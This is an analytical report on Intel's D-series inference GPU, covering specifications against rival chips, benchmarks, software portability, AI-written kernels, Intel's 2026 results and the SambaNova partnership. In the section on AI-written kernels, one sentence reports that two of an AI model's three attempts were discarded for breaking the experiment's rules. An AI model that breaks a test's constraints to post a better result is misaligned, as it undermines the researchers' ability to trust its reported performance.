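Intel's description of the chip as "prefill optimized" is therefore fair. The chip suits agents especially well because they tend to read long files and records of their own earlier steps, then write short commands. Although the chip is efficiently balanced for this work, bigger GPUs finish the same prompt much sooner.

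### How do rival chips compare?

The table compares the makers' specifications. Nvidia and AMD often advertise speeds that assume half the weights are zero. Few language models can use this speedup, so the FP8 figures here exclude it. The last column divides memory capacity by bandwidth, which gives the time the chip needs to read its whole memory once. Each step takes about this long when the memory is full and everything in it is in use.

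| Chip | Memory | Bandwidth | Peak FP8 speed | Power | Time to read all memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel D-series, Intel's card | 160 GB LPDDR5X | 1.5 TB/s | 1.3 petaflops | 350 W | 107 ms |
| Intel D-series, largest card | 480 GB LPDDR5X | 1.5 TB/s | 1.3 petaflops | 350 W | 320 ms |
| Nvidia RTX PRO 6000, server version | 96 GB GDDR7 | 1.6 TB/s | about 1 petaflop | up to 600 W | 60 ms |
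| Nvidia H200 NVL | 141 GB HBM3E | 4.8 TB/s | 1.7 petaflops | up to 600 W | 29 ms |
| Nvidia B300 | 288 GB HBM3E | 8 TB/s | about 5 petaflops | up to 1,400 W | 36 ms |
| Nvidia Rubin | 288 GB HBM4 | 22 TB/s | 17.5 petaflops | well over 1,000 W | 13 ms |
| AMD MI355X | 288 GB HBM3E | 8 TB/s | 5 petaflops | 1,400 W | 36 ms |
| AMD MI455X | 432 GB HBM4 | 19.6 TB/s | 20 petaflops | well over 1,000 W | 22 ms |

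When Intel published the D-series' speed, Tom's Hardware compared it with Rubin, the newest Nvidia design covered here. Rubin has 13 times the arithmetic speed of the D-series and nearly 15 times the bandwidth, but the D-series can have more memory. Rubin does about 800 operations for every byte it can read and the D-series does about 870, so the D-series is not unusually short of bandwidth for its arithmetic speed.

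Mohan and Jiang describe the chip as designed for tokens per watt, but the D-series has a clear lead per watt only in memory capacity, with 1.4 GB per watt on the largest card and about 0.2 on the B300. It has less bandwidth per watt than the B300. Its peak compute is 3.7 trillion FP8 operations a second per watt, which is twice that of the RTX PRO 6000 and about level with the B300 and the MI355X. Rubin is more efficient at peak, since it would have to draw more than 4,700 watts to fall below the D-series and it draws far less.

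For a company that wants to use its existing servers, the closer rivals are the RTX PRO 6000 and the H200 NVL, since both are air-cooled PCIe cards. Intel's own card has 67% more memory than the RTX PRO 6000, almost the same bandwidth and a somewhat higher peak speed, and it draws 250 watts less. The H200 NVL has three times the bandwidth of Intel's card and would be better for decode if price and power didn't matter. Killian calls memory capacity the big selling point of the D-series, "not speed", which is truer of the 480 GB versions than of Intel's own card, which has only 19 GB more than the H200 NVL.

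Other companies have tried cheaper memory too. In October 2025, Qualcomm announced the AI200, which has 768 GB of LPDDR memory per card, more than any version of the D-series. Qualcomm didn't give its bandwidth or FP8 speed, so nobody could do the same calculation for it. The company also announced a successor, the AI250, which would do some of its computing close to the memory and have more than ten times the effective bandwidth, so Qualcomm seems to agree that capacity alone isn't enough.

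Nvidia took a different approach with Rubin CPX, a chip for prefill that was to have 128 GB of GDDR7. It was the most direct competitor to a prefill-optimized Intel GPU, but Nvidia has canceled it, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Bemutatkozott az Intel Crescent Island GPU-ja* (2026). The cancellation leaves Intel with less competition, though it may also mean Nvidia saw too little demand for a separate prefill chip.

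The memory may not be as cheap as Intel hoped. LPDDR5X costs less per gigabyte than HBM, but the 2026 shortage has affected both. Schroth points out that PC builders find even a 32 GB kit from the same family of memory expensive, and one D-series card has 480 GB, as much as 15 of those kits. Changes in memory prices will therefore affect the card's price far more than that of a 96 GB card, and server makers will compete with phone and laptop companies for the same chips.

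### What have the tests shown?

No independent benchmark of the D-series seems to have been published by early December 2026, and few people could have run one. ServerNews' *Анонсирован Intel GPU D270, оптимизированный для инференса агентного ИИ* (2026) reported in October that Intel had begun sending engineering samples to server makers, cloud providers and software developers.

Intel published its own results in November, around the SC26 supercomputing conference. *Intel Benchmarks Show 350W GPU D270 Beating NVIDIA’s RTX PRO 6000* (Killian, 2026) compares the two cards on four methods of pricing options, which are contracts to buy or sell an asset at a set price. The D270 was 5.9 times as fast on one simulation of European options, which the holder can exercise only on the final day, and 1.92 times as fast on a simulation of American options, which the holder can exercise early. On average,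 it was 4.5 times as fast, according to HardverFokusz.hu.

These results have almost nothing to do with language models. Killian attributes the gap partly to 64-bit arithmetic, which Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000 does very slowly. It can do about 1.9 trillion 64-bit operations a second, and the D270 can probably do about 10 trillion, so one would expect the D270 to lead by around five times. A bank might buy the D270 for this reason, but AI models don't use 64-bit numbers.

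Intel also ran AI tests against the same Nvidia card. HardverFokusz.hu reports 29% lower latency and 1.12 times the throughput, but doesn't name the model or the batch size. The throughput figure is plausible because the D270 has slightly less bandwidth than its rival and perhaps 30% more arithmetic speed, and 1.12 falls between those two ratios. If both cards drew their full rated power, the D270 would have done nearly twice as much work per watt. Intel's lead could be much larger with a model too big for 96 GB, since the customer would need two Nvidia cards.

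The best evidence on language models comes from Intel's older Arc Pro cards, which share much of the D-series design. MLPerf is a set of AI benchmarks that companies run on their own hardware under common rules. In version 6.0, Intel ran gpt-oss-120b, an open mixture-of-experts model from OpenAI, on several sets of cards. Wccftech gives results for offline tests, where the system can process requests in any order, and server tests, where it must answer within set times. The bandwidth and arithmetic figures below are totals from Intel's specifications for the cards.

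| GPUs | Memory | Total bandwidth | Total 8-bit speed | Offline tokens/s | Server tokens/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four B60 | 96 GB | 1.8 TB/s | 0.79 petaops | 841 | 452 |
| Four B70 | 128 GB | 2.4 TB/s | 1.47 petaops | 1,537 | 952 |
| Eight B60 | 192 GB | 3.6 TB/s | 1.58 petaops | 1,602 | 884 |

(A petaop is a thousand trillion operations a second. The B60 systems used cards with two GPUs each, as Intel notes.)

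Eight B60s have 50% more bandwidth than four B70s but only 7% more arithmetic speed. They produced 4% more tokens offline and fewer under server conditions. Four B70s beat four B60s by 83% with only a third more bandwidth. Across all three systems, offline speed is almost exactly proportional to arithmetic speed and has little relation to bandwidth. These results, from a sparse model with 128 experts per layer, support Intel's view that a busy server needs more than bandwidth.

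The result may not apply unchanged to the D-series, for two reasons. Eight GPUs lose more time exchanging data than four do, which hides some of the benefit of their bandwidth. The Arc cards also use some of their arithmetic capacity to convert this model's weights, most of which are in a 4-bit floating-point format. The D-series won't need that conversion, and it has more arithmetic capacity for each byte of bandwidth than the B70, so memory is more likely to limit its speed.

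One D270 has about 2.5 times the bandwidth of a B70 and 3.5 times the arithmetic speed. If its speedup over a B70 on gpt-oss-120b falls between those ratios, it would produce roughly 970 to 1,350 tokens a second offline. That would be somewhat less than four B70s produce, but the D270 draws 350 watts, while four B70s draw up to 920.

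## Can software written for Nvidia's GPUs run on Intel's?

An Intel GPU can't run a program compiled for an Nvidia GPU, because the two chips use different instructions. But most developers write AI models in PyTorch, an open-source Python framework that works with both. A company that runs only well-known open models can therefore switch with few changes, but one that has written its own Nvidia code for speed has to rewrite much of it.

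### What is CUDA?

CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its GPUs, came out in 2007, years before the AI boom. It now includes ready-made code for common AI tasks, tools for finding bugs, and software for training one model on thousands of chips, according to 凤凰网科技's *英伟达护城河告急* (2026), a Chinese report on a Business Insider article.

Software is tied to Nvidia's GPUs in large part because programmers tune the fastest kernels closely to one chip. An Nvidia GPU runs threads in groups of 32, and its kernels usually copy data into a small shared memory before a special instruction loads it for the tensor cores. Intel's Ponte Vecchio feeds its matrix engines in groups of 16 and has no equivalent instruction, so a fast kernel loads the data through the first-level cache.

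In *SyclKittens*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much one such choice matters. Their matrix multiplication on Ponte Vecchio ran at 37% of the speed of Intel's own library when it used blocks 16 numbers wide, which fill only half of a 64-byte cache line, the unit in which the cache delivers data. Widening the blocks to 32 numbers raised this to 68% without changing the result of the calculation.

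A company with hundreds of kernels would have to repeat this work for each one and then maintain two versions of it. 凤凰网科技 writes that companies have built millions of lines of code and many internal procedures around CUDA. Amazon's internal documents describe CUDA as a major obstacle to the adoption of the company's own AI chips.

### One request, from top to bottom

A chatbot that runs on an Intel GPU can pass users' questions to vLLM, an open-source program that serves language models. vLLM groups requests into batches and manages their KV caches. It accepts requests in the same format as OpenAI's service on any chip it supports, so the application doesn't need to be rewritten when the chip changes. Intel also packages vLLM as its own product, and Intel's *Supported Features* lists OpenAI's programming kit and LangChain among the compatible tools.

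vLLM runs the model through PyTorch. It also has its own kernels for steps that need extra speed. On Intel GPUs, many of these come from a plugin that vLLM loads when it starts, PyPI's *vllm-xpu-kernels*. The model's code hardly changes at this level. A programmer who has written "cuda" as the name of the device writes "xpu" instead.

PyTorch then needs a kernel for each operation, which it gets in one of three main ways. For ordinary matrix multiplication, it calls oneDNN, Intel's library of tuned kernels. Other kernels are written in Triton, a Python-based language for GPU code, or SYCL, an open standard for programming many kinds of chip in C++. Intel groups its SYCL compiler and libraries such as oneDNN under the name oneAPI.

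Triton is the most portable of these. Spoczynski, Fleischer and colleagues explain in *Xe-Forge* (2026) that Triton's compiler translates a kernel in several stages and produces code for a particular maker's chips only near the end. That code is in a format called PTX for Nvidia and SPIR-V for Intel, and a separate Intel compiler turns the SPIR-V into instructions for the GPU.

Finally, the software passes the kernel to Level Zero, Intel's low-level interface to the driver. Level Zero reserves memory on the card and queues the kernel for the GPU to run. The GPU produces every token of the answer this way.

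| Layer | On Nvidia | On Intel | What the user has to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Request to vLLM | The same request | Nothing |
| Serving program | vLLM with CUDA kernels | vLLM with Intel's plugin | The installation |
| Framework | PyTorch, device "cuda" | PyTorch, device "xpu" | A few words of code |
| Triton kernels | Compiled through PTX | Compiled through SPIR-V | Often only the tuning |
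| C++ kernels | CUDA | SYCL | Most of the code |
| Libraries | cuDNN, NCCL | oneDNN, oneCCL | Nothing, if PyTorch calls them |
| Driver | CUDA driver | Level Zero | The installation |

Intel's SYCLomatic tool automatically translates much of a CUDA program into SYCL. Programmers still have to finish the translation and tune the result, since a kernel whose block sizes suit Nvidia's chips may be slow on Intel's.

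### What works in the standard releases?

PyTorch's standard releases have supported Intel GPUs since version 2.5 in October 2024, at first as a prototype. PyTorch's guide, *Getting Started on Intel GPU*, covers training and inference. Users can run a model one operation at a time or use torch.compile, which combines operations into fewer kernels. As of July 2026, the guide's list of validated hardware included Ponte Vecchio, Arc cards and recent PC processors, but not the D-series, which was not yet on sale. The guide listed no number formats smaller than 16 bits, although Intel advertises the D-series by its speed in FP8, an 8-bit format.

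vLLM's support for Intel GPUs is less mature. The project's installation guide, *GPU*, still described it in June 2026 as "basic model inference and serving". The project supplies precompiled CUDA code for Nvidia's GPUs and ready-made packages for AMD's. On Intel GPUs, vLLM can convert 16-bit weights to FP8 as it loads them. This can raise throughput by up to 1.6 times, though vLLM doesn't necessarily do the arithmetic in 8 bits.

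The list of missing features has been getting shorter. In a post online in November 2025, Intel said it would soon add speculative decoding and sliding-window attention to vLLM. Sliding-window attention, which limits how far back each token can attend, now works. Google's open model Gemma 4 uses it in some layers, and Hugging Face's *Run Gemma 4 on Intel® Arc™ GPUs Out-Of-the-Box* reports that vLLM's Triton attention kernels run it without changes. Separate kernels based on SYCL-TLA, Intel's library of templates for fast matrix code, make it faster. Intel also contributed kernels for the model's mixture-of-experts layers.

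A model can also run correctly but slowly. Jiang and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, on half of a Ponte Vecchio, which appears to software as a separate GPU. With PyTorch 2.10 and torch.compile, it produced about 25 tokens a second for one user with a short prompt. The model's 16-bit weights take up 16 GB and must be read for each token. Allen and colleagues measured a read speed of about 1,050 GB a second on half of a Ponte Vecchio, which limits output to around 65 tokens a second. Jiang and colleagues' own kernels reached 49 on the same hardware.

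The difference in prefill was small for short prompts but grew with length. At 8,192 tokens, the researchers' version processed 7,600 tokens a second and the standard one 3,700. With two such prompts at once, the standard version ran out of memory. PyTorch's attention code for this GPU stored a complete table comparing every token with every earlier one, while newer methods work through the table in pieces without storing all of it. Companies that use vLLM avoid this problem because vLLM has its own attention kernels, but a researcher who runs a model directly in PyTorch may not.

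Intel promises full "Day 0" support for the D-series, with tested drivers and good performance from the start. Basic functions will probably work, because the card shares its software with Arc and Ponte Vecchio. Good performance will take more effort, because the deeper matrix engines and the FP4 format need new kernels.

### What do the MLPerf results show?

Intel entered its Arc Pro cards in MLPerf version 5.1 in September 2025 and version 6.0 in April 2026. In the 2025 round, it ran a Llama model with 8 billion weights on the B60. Intel (2025) reported that the card delivered up to 1.25 times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000 and up to four times that of the L40S, an older Nvidia card. A cheap card can win this comparison even if it is much slower, so the result is evidence about price more than software.

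Comparing results on the same hardware is a better test. Intel reported that software changes alone made eight B60s up to 1.18 times as fast in version 6.0 as in version 5.1. That is a useful gain for seven months of work, but it also means the earlier software left at least that much speed unused.

The scores for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b show that the software can divide a model among several cards in one server. Going from four B60s to eight multiplied the speed by 1.90 in the offline test and by 1.96 in the server test. The B70 has about 1.9 times the arithmetic speed of its predecessor and a third more bandwidth. It was 1.51 times as fast on average across the models Intel tested, so the software used much of the added capacity.

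Intel's systems were much slower in the server test, which has time limits, than in the offline test. On gpt-oss-120b, the drop was 38% for four B70s and about 45% for the B60 systems. Nvidia lists 1,046,150 tokens a second offline for the same model and 1,096,770 in the server test, so its speed didn't drop. Faster hardware explains part of this difference, because a fast GPU can serve more users before any of them waits too long. Nvidia may also have used different systems for the two tests. Better scheduling of prompts and answers by the serving software could explain some of the difference too.

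The totals are weak evidence about software. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* (2026) warns that the companies used different systems, models and test conditions. If Nvidia had used all 288 GPUs for the offline score, each would have produced about 3,600 tokens a second, more than nine times as many as a B70. Hardware alone could explain that gap, because a B300 has 13 times the B70's bandwidth.

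Nvidia has a clearer lead in the number of models it supports well enough to enter in MLPerf. It was the only company with results for every model in version 6.0, according to Kim's *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again*. Intel presented GPU results for four of the benchmarks.

### Can AI write the missing kernels?

In 2026 several groups used AI to write or tune GPU code, including code for Intel's chips. Spoczynski and colleagues at Intel gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 working Triton kernels and notes about Intel's hardware. Their system, Xe-Forge, prompted the model for a faster version of each kernel, ran it on an Arc Pro B70, checked its output against PyTorch's and sent any errors back to the model for another attempt.

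They tested 97 kernels, each combining several operations. All the final versions were correct, and two-thirds were faster than ordinary PyTorch. The average speedup was 1.17 times, but nine kernels account for all of it. Each of the nine became more than five times as fast, and one became 82 times as fast. Those nine alone would have raised the average to at least 1.19, so the other 88 must have been slightly slower than PyTorch on average. The largest gains came from removing unnecessary calculations, which would help on any company's GPU. The system did better on attention, where it made kernels 2 to 13 times as fast.

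Jiang and colleagues, several of whom also work at Intel, ran a more controlled experiment on Ponte Vecchio. They asked five AI models to write a matrix multiplication from scratch and let each one test its code up to 20 times. In some attempts, the models used plain SYCL and Intel's documentation. In others, they also had SyclKittens, a library in which the researchers had already worked out how to arrange data for the matrix engines and fetch it in time. The table shows the best of three attempts, with its speed given as a share of oneDNN's.

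| AI model | Plain SYCL | With SyclKittens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.7% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 11.0% | 87.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 57.5% | 82.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.5% | 94.2% |

In plain SYCL, Haiku and Sonnet didn't use the matrix engines. Opus 4.8 did, but groups of threads in its code kept requesting the same data instead of sharing it. SyclKittens helped Sonnet, GPT-5.6-Sol and Opus 4.8 a lot, so those three probably struggled mainly because they didn't know enough about Intel's hardware. It didn't help Haiku. Opus 5 gained less because its plain SYCL code was already fairly close to oneDNN. However, only one of its three plain SYCL attempts counted, because the other two broke the experiment's rules.

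The results for attention were less consistent. Sonnet's and Opus 4.8's best kernels were slower with SyclKittens alone than with plain SYCL, but example code for other GPUs helped Opus 4.8 reach 80% of the speed of PyTorch's standard attention. The researchers would also have to adapt and retest the library for the D-series, which moves data differently and connects cards through PCIe switches.

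AI companies have reported faster progress on AMD's chips. Tom Brown of Anthropic said in July 2026 that one engineer had left Claude to adapt a leading Anthropic model to AMD's MI355 over a weekend (李, *一周末打通AMD全套适配*). By Monday, the team had a chart showing the model's speed rising throughout the weekend. *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding* (Downing, 2026) reports that Claude took about three days to get prompt processing working for one model, a job that could previously take up to 12 months. Anthropic has expert engineers and access to its own strongest models, so an ordinary company may need longer.

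### Does CUDA still matter for inference?

Nvidia's competitors say CUDA has lost much of its importance. Andrew Dieckman, who runs AMD's data center GPU business, said he hardly discusses it with customers any more because they work with serving programs and never touch the code underneath (快科技, *NVIDIA最深的护城河要凉*, 2026). The article also points out AMD's commercial interest. Marshall Choy of the Korean chip start-up Rebellions told Business Insider that CUDA is no longer decisive in inference. Nvidia replied that inference and agents will need more joint optimization of hardware and software, which would favor the company that makes both.

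Dieckman and Choy are largely right when a company runs a popular open model on one server, which is the main use Intel intends for the D-series. PyTorch, vLLM and Triton hide most of the differences between chips, and Gemma 4 shows that a new model can work on Intel's GPUs without a rewrite. A buyer may still choose Nvidia to be safe. 快科技 notes that AI data centers often cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so proven software can be worth more than a lower price.

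Nvidia's advantage is larger when many chips work on one model. When Jiang and colleagues split Llama 3.1 8B across several GPUs, each exchange during decode carried only 8 KB per user, so the time needed to start it mattered more than the speed of the link. For 24 KB messages, their routines were 1.8 to 3.3 times as fast as Intel's standard communication library, oneCCL. Their complete decoder was up to 2.9 times as fast on four GPUs. The gap between the routines and oneCCL was much smaller for messages of about 100 MB. oneCCL was slightly faster in two of the four kinds of exchange, and the researchers' routines were 10% and 20% faster in the other two. The D-series partly avoids the slow small exchanges because many models fit in a single card's memory.

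Nvidia can use AI to write kernels too, and Ankit Patel, an Nvidia vice president, said the company already uses coding agents to develop CUDA. Spoczynski and colleagues describe an Nvidia agent that worked on attention kernels for seven days and beat the company's own library by up to 3.5%. On Intel's Ponte Vecchio, Llama 3.1 8B ran 1.59 times as fast with kernels that engineers and agents wrote together as with torch.compile. These tests measure different things, but they suggest that Intel has more to gain from AI-written code, because Nvidia's engineers have already done most of the tuning by hand.

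## What has Intel done with its GPU plans since February 2026?

Since February 2026, Intel has given Crescent Island a product name, sent samples to customers and presented the chip at four trade events. As of early December, Intel had not begun selling the chip. The company's growth during the year came mainly from Xeon CPUs, and its biggest problem was making enough of them.

### Record growth, almost none of it from GPUs

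Intel's revenue rose 21% to $16.5 billion in the quarter that ended September 26. Xinhua's *Intel Q3 revenue rises 21 pct, net income falls 18 pct* (2026) reports that data center and AI revenue rose 78%, the fastest growth in 15 years, while revenue from the group that sells PC chips fell 5%.

| Quarter of 2026 | Data center and AI | PCs and physical AI |
|---|---|---|
| First | about $5.1 billion | about $7.7 billion |
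| Second | $6.3 billion | $8.9 billion |
| Third | $7.3 billion | $8.1 billion |

(The first-quarter figures are estimates from the growth rates that Tan and Zinsner gave in July.)

The D-series had almost no part in this. Intel was still supplying only samples in October, and samples bring in little or no money. Intel also sells Gaudi 3 and the Arc Pro cards. In July, Zinsner gave investors growth rates for custom chips but no revenue figure for either of these products.

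On the October 29 earnings call, Tan talked mostly about shortages. He said he was disappointed that Intel could not meet demand and gave three reasons, according to Martin's CRN article *Intel’s CEO Is ‘Disappointed’ It Couldn’t Meet ‘Strong’ CPU Demand* (2026). The Intel 3 manufacturing process, used for many Xeons, still had problems with yield and production speed. The whole industry was short of organic substrates, the small boards inside a chip package that connect the silicon to the rest of the computer. Finally, an explosion that month at an Intel factory in Israel had killed two workers and shut the plant, which would reduce shipments of older server CPUs in the fourth quarter.

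These shortages affect the GPU plans because a GPU made in Intel's own factories could take capacity from Xeons. Intel's data center group earned an operating profit of 40% of revenue in the second quarter, mostly from Xeons. Intel could avoid this conflict by having TSMC make the GPUs, but Tan told investors in July that advanced wafers were scarce across the industry.

Intel is raising money to build more capacity. Martin reports a $20 billion share sale in August, while Blackwood (2026), in *Intel’s Q3’26 financial results*, puts it at $23 billion. The second figure is exactly 15% higher, and banks handling a share sale usually have an option to buy that much extra, so both figures are probably right. In July, Zinsner had already raised planned 2026 capital spending to more than $20 billion and said 2027 would be well above that.

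Intel's shares fell by about 16% after its October results because its fourth-quarter forecast was weak (Martin, 2026, *Intel Hits 15-Year Data Center Growth Record*). Memory had become so expensive that people were buying fewer PCs, and Intel expected its PC sales to drop by 20% from one quarter to the next. In November, HardverFokusz.hu reported that shareholders were suing Intel's executives, accusing them of hiding the slowdown. Because of the slump, Intel also ships fewer GPUs, since most of them are built into its PC processors.

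### How much did Tan say about GPUs?

Tan barely mentioned GPUs in his January remarks to investors, and his public answer at the Cisco summit did little to change that. In July, he told investors that Intel's three strategically important assets were its x86 CPUs, its packaging technology (the methods for joining several dies into one chip) and its factories.

Tan and Zinsner used the word "GPUs" only once in their prepared remarks that day, when Tan described the range of chips Intel can design and build, from "traditional CPUs and GPUs" to chips made for a single purpose. He didn't mention Crescent Island, although Intel had shown it at Computex the month before. Zinsner spent longer on the graphics inside PC processors, which he said PC makers had put into more than 40 designs. He also mentioned the Arc G-series, a new line of processors for handheld gaming devices. At the end, he named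 physical AI, custom chips, advanced packaging and making wafers for other companies as newer businesses that could each bring in several billion dollars a year, but he didn't include data center GPUs.

Tan may have said little about the next accelerator because earnings calls focus on revenue and the chip is not on sale. But he gave a detailed update on 14A, which was also more than a year from volume production, so he does discuss distant projects with investors when he thinks they matter. He may also have been cautious. Gelsinger's forecast for Gaudi was missed, which gives Tan good reason to say little about the next accelerator until customers have ordered it.

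In October, Tan said supplying more Xeons was Intel's "immediate priority." Martin's account of the call doesn't quote Tan on Intel's own GPUs, though he may have mentioned them. Blackwood lists the D-series among the quarter's product news, after a deal with Oracle to supply Xeons.

Intel's data center staff said much more than Tan did. At the OCP summit on October 12, they presented the D-series as one part of a system in which software sends each task to the most suitable chip. Nicolas Dubé, who runs the data center systems group, summed this up as "put every prompt in its place." In the same announcement, Intel described Xeon as the foundation of that system, with GPUs and "specialized accelerators" working alongside it. Techzine had quoted Kechichian making a similar point in June, that the CPU "remains the control plane for the modern AI infrastructure". The October presentation is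 the closest Intel has come to setting out the AI strategy that Tan promised in January to refine.

An Intel executive would be expected to say that, but Xeon sales have grown quickly as companies deploy more AI agents, and for now the AI boom is helping Intel mainly through this existing product line.

### Can customers buy a D-series card?

Some customers had samples as of October, so Intel met its target of sending them in the second half of 2026. *인텔, AI 추론용 GPU 'D시리즈' 공개…에이전틱 AI 시장 공략* (권, 2026), a Korean report on the OCP announcement, says Intel was working with server makers, cloud companies and software firms to bring the card to market. TechSpot reported in August that the official launch would follow in 2027.

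A few months between samples and sales is normal for a server card. Server makers have to check that the card stays cool in their machines and works with their firmware, and software companies need real hardware to tune their kernels. Engineering samples can also reveal faults in the chip, and a fault serious enough to require a new version of the chip can easily add several months.

Intel has not published a price and has described its partners only by type, such as server manufacturers, makers of ready-to-use AI appliances, and "neoclouds" (smaller cloud companies that mainly rent out AI hardware). The large companies it named in the second half of 2026 had mostly agreed to something else.

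| Company | What Intel announced | Intel products involved |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Several years of collaboration on cloud servers | Xeon, including the coming Diamond Rapids |
| Microsoft | Wider collaboration on its Azure cloud | Xeon and advanced packaging |
| Fortinet | A security processor | Custom chip |
| Meta | A demonstration of its open model Muse Spark Open | D-series and Xeon |

Intel's most recent agreement is with Microsoft. Intel (2026) announced it on November 18, five weeks after presenting the D-series, and listed packaging, Xeon processors, memory efficiency and security as its subjects. Intel did not list GPUs, although Microsoft runs a very large number of AI models and would be a very useful first customer for an inference GPU.

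Meta is the only one of the four with a link to the D-series, and the link is weak. Intel showed that an open model from Meta would run on the coming cards. Anyone can run an open model, so this is useful evidence about Intel's software but not about whether Meta intends to buy the hardware.

The D-series may suit smaller customers better because it fits into air-cooled servers they already own. A senior executive at a US company that builds systems with Intel's chips told Martin that his business customers were not yet building data centers for AI agents, but that he expected them to move more inference onto their own premises. Intel is targeting that market. However, he is one anonymous executive, and he was talking about demand for CPUs.

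### A second market in scientific computing

In November, Intel presented the D270 to a different group of customers at the SC26 conference. *Intel wants to change how supercomputers operate with emerging technologies* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a pitch that combined the D-series with Diamond Rapids, a Xeon with up to 256 cores. Intel also demonstrated seismic modeling, which oil companies and geologists use to work out what lies underground from how vibrations travel through rock. HardverFokusz.hu reports that the card will come with air or liquid cooling, and in a two-GPU version.

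Only the air-cooled card fits the original idea of a GPU for ordinary servers. Liquid cooling and two GPUs per card let a customer fit more GPUs in a rack, which matters much more to a supercomputer center than to a company adding one card to an existing machine.

Intel had announced the chip as an inference GPU, but the option-pricing results it published that month depend on 64-bit arithmetic. Killian thought the D270 was unusually well suited to this kind of work. Nvidia has put less 64-bit hardware into its recent AI chips, so scientists and banks now have fewer good choices. Intel also already has users at Argonne whose programs run on the Xe family.

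The opportunity may not last, because Nvidia has announced a version of Rubin for scientific computing, due in 2028, according to HardverFokusz.hu. If the D-series goes on sale in 2027, it will have perhaps a year before that chip arrives. Scientific computing is also a much smaller market than AI, and Intel has already tried relying on it, with Xeon Phi and then Ponte Vecchio.

### The memory shortage

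Wccftech expected LPDDR5X to give Intel an advantage in performance for the price because HBM was scarce and expensive, but the shortage now affects nearly all memory. Tan said in October that he expected the PC slump to last until memory prices and supply began to return to normal. His suppliers had told him in February that this would not happen before 2028, so the D-series will probably go on sale during the shortage.

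Every $10 increase in the price of a gigabyte of memory adds $1,600 to the cost of Intel's own 160 GB card and $4,800 to the cost of a 480 GB card. The same increase would add $960 to the cost of Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000, which has 96 GB of a different kind of memory.

Price is a bigger worry than supply. A hundred thousand of the largest cards would need 48 million GB of memory, about as much as four million phones with 12 GB each. Phone makers sell more than a billion phones a year, so Intel's share would be tiny. But Intel would have to outbid other buyers, including rich ones such as Nvidia, which uses LPDDR5X as the main memory for its server CPUs. Its newest, Vera, supports up to 1.5 TB, so each one can need as much memory as three of Intel's largest cards.

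Intel told investors in July that it was securing supplies of memory, but did not say for which products. The manufacturers that build the larger cards may have to buy the memory themselves. If so, they would bear the risk that its price changes between the order and the sale, and some might build cards with less than 480 GB.

### What does SambaNova add?

Intel has arranged for SambaNova's newest chip, the SN50, to handle decode, the part of inference that suits the D-series least. SambaNova is a California start-up that designs AI accelerators. The system the two companies propose also uses GPUs for prefill and Xeon CPUs to run the agents and the programs they call on. Engineers call this division of work disaggregated inference.

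Suppose an agent is using Qwen3-235B to fix a bug. A Xeon server collects 32,000 tokens of code and sends them to a D-series GPU, which takes at least 2.3 seconds to process them and produces a KV cache of about 3 GB. Sending the cache to the SambaNova SN50 chips over a 400-gigabit network takes about 0.06 seconds. The SN50s then generate a command of perhaps 500 tokens, and the Xeon server carries it out by running the program's tests.

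The test results go back to the GPU as new text. To process them, the GPU needs the keys and values for all the earlier text. Keeping its own copy and fetching only the part for the 500 tokens the SN50s generated is simpler than fetching the whole cache. The largest D-series card can hold the caches for about 80 such sessions alongside the model's weights, so its large memory is useful even if the card never does any decoding.

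An operator could use a second D-series card for decode instead. The first card can finish a prompt every 2.3 seconds, so the second would have to produce about 220 tokens a second to keep up. It could do that only by serving about 64 sessions together, and each session would then get around 3.5 tokens a second. The 500-token command would take well over two minutes, compared with the 2.3 seconds that the GPU spent reading the code. (These are upper limits on speed, from the card's published bandwidth and with 8-bit numbers.)

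SambaNova designed its chips to avoid this delay. A GPU usually runs a model as a series of kernels, and each kernel may write its results to memory for the next one to read. SambaNova's chips lay out many operations side by side and pass results directly between them. They also combine three kinds of memory: a small amount on the chip, some HBM, and a large amount of ordinary server memory. The fast memory holds what the chip needs for the next token, while the slower server memory can hold models that are not in use.

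Intel and SambaNova announced their collaboration in February 2026, three weeks after the Cisco summit. SambaNova agreed to build its cloud service on Xeon servers, and the two companies planned to sell their products together. Intel's venture capital arm joined a $350 million funding round for SambaNova. Tan told investors in July that the arrangement would run for several years, and Zinsner mentioned related work on complete racks with Foxconn, which assembles servers.

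Tan used to be SambaNova's chairman, and his venture capital firm, Walden International, was one of its first investors. In late 2025, Intel discussed buying the company for about $1.6 billion, but the talks ended without a deal. Tan's history with SambaNova gives him unusual knowledge of its technology but also a possible conflict of interest, since a contract with Intel makes SambaNova more valuable to its early investors. The technical case for working with SambaNova doesn't depend on Tan, since many operators already separate prefill from decode.

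The drawback for Intel's GPU business is that the plan doesn't require customers to use Intel GPUs. Customers would buy the decode chips from SambaNova, and with suitable software to move the cache, an Nvidia GPU could do the prefill just as well. Intel would sell the Xeons in either case, so the plan makes sense for a company whose main AI product is a CPU. It also gives the D-series a role in which its slow memory hardly matters, but Intel still has to persuade customers to choose it.

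### Custom chips

Intel now calls its custom-chip business Design Services. The business's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was nearly triple that of a year earlier and about 20% higher than in the first quarter. Revenue had passed an annual rate of $1 billion by January, so unless it shrank in the first quarter, it must have reached at least $300 million in the second, or about 5% of data center revenue.

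Most of this work doesn't compete with GPUs. The chips Intel has built so far mainly handle networking, and the one it is developing with Fortinet will inspect traffic for security threats. A good network chip complements the GPUs in a server because it frees the CPUs for other work.

Tan said in July that Intel was expanding "from networking to compute and eventually accelerators". A custom AI accelerator could well replace a GPU. Google, for example, designs its TPUs with Broadcom and so needs fewer Nvidia GPUs. A cloud company that ordered its own inference chip from Intel would have less reason to buy the D-series.

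Intel might prefer that outcome. A customer who orders a custom chip usually pays part of the development cost and commits to a volume in advance, while Intel has to design a GPU at its own expense and then find buyers. A custom chip also needs to run only one company's models, so weak general-purpose software, which hurt Gaudi, matters less. But only a few companies are big enough to order their own accelerator, and the businesses that might buy a D-series card for an existing server are not among them.

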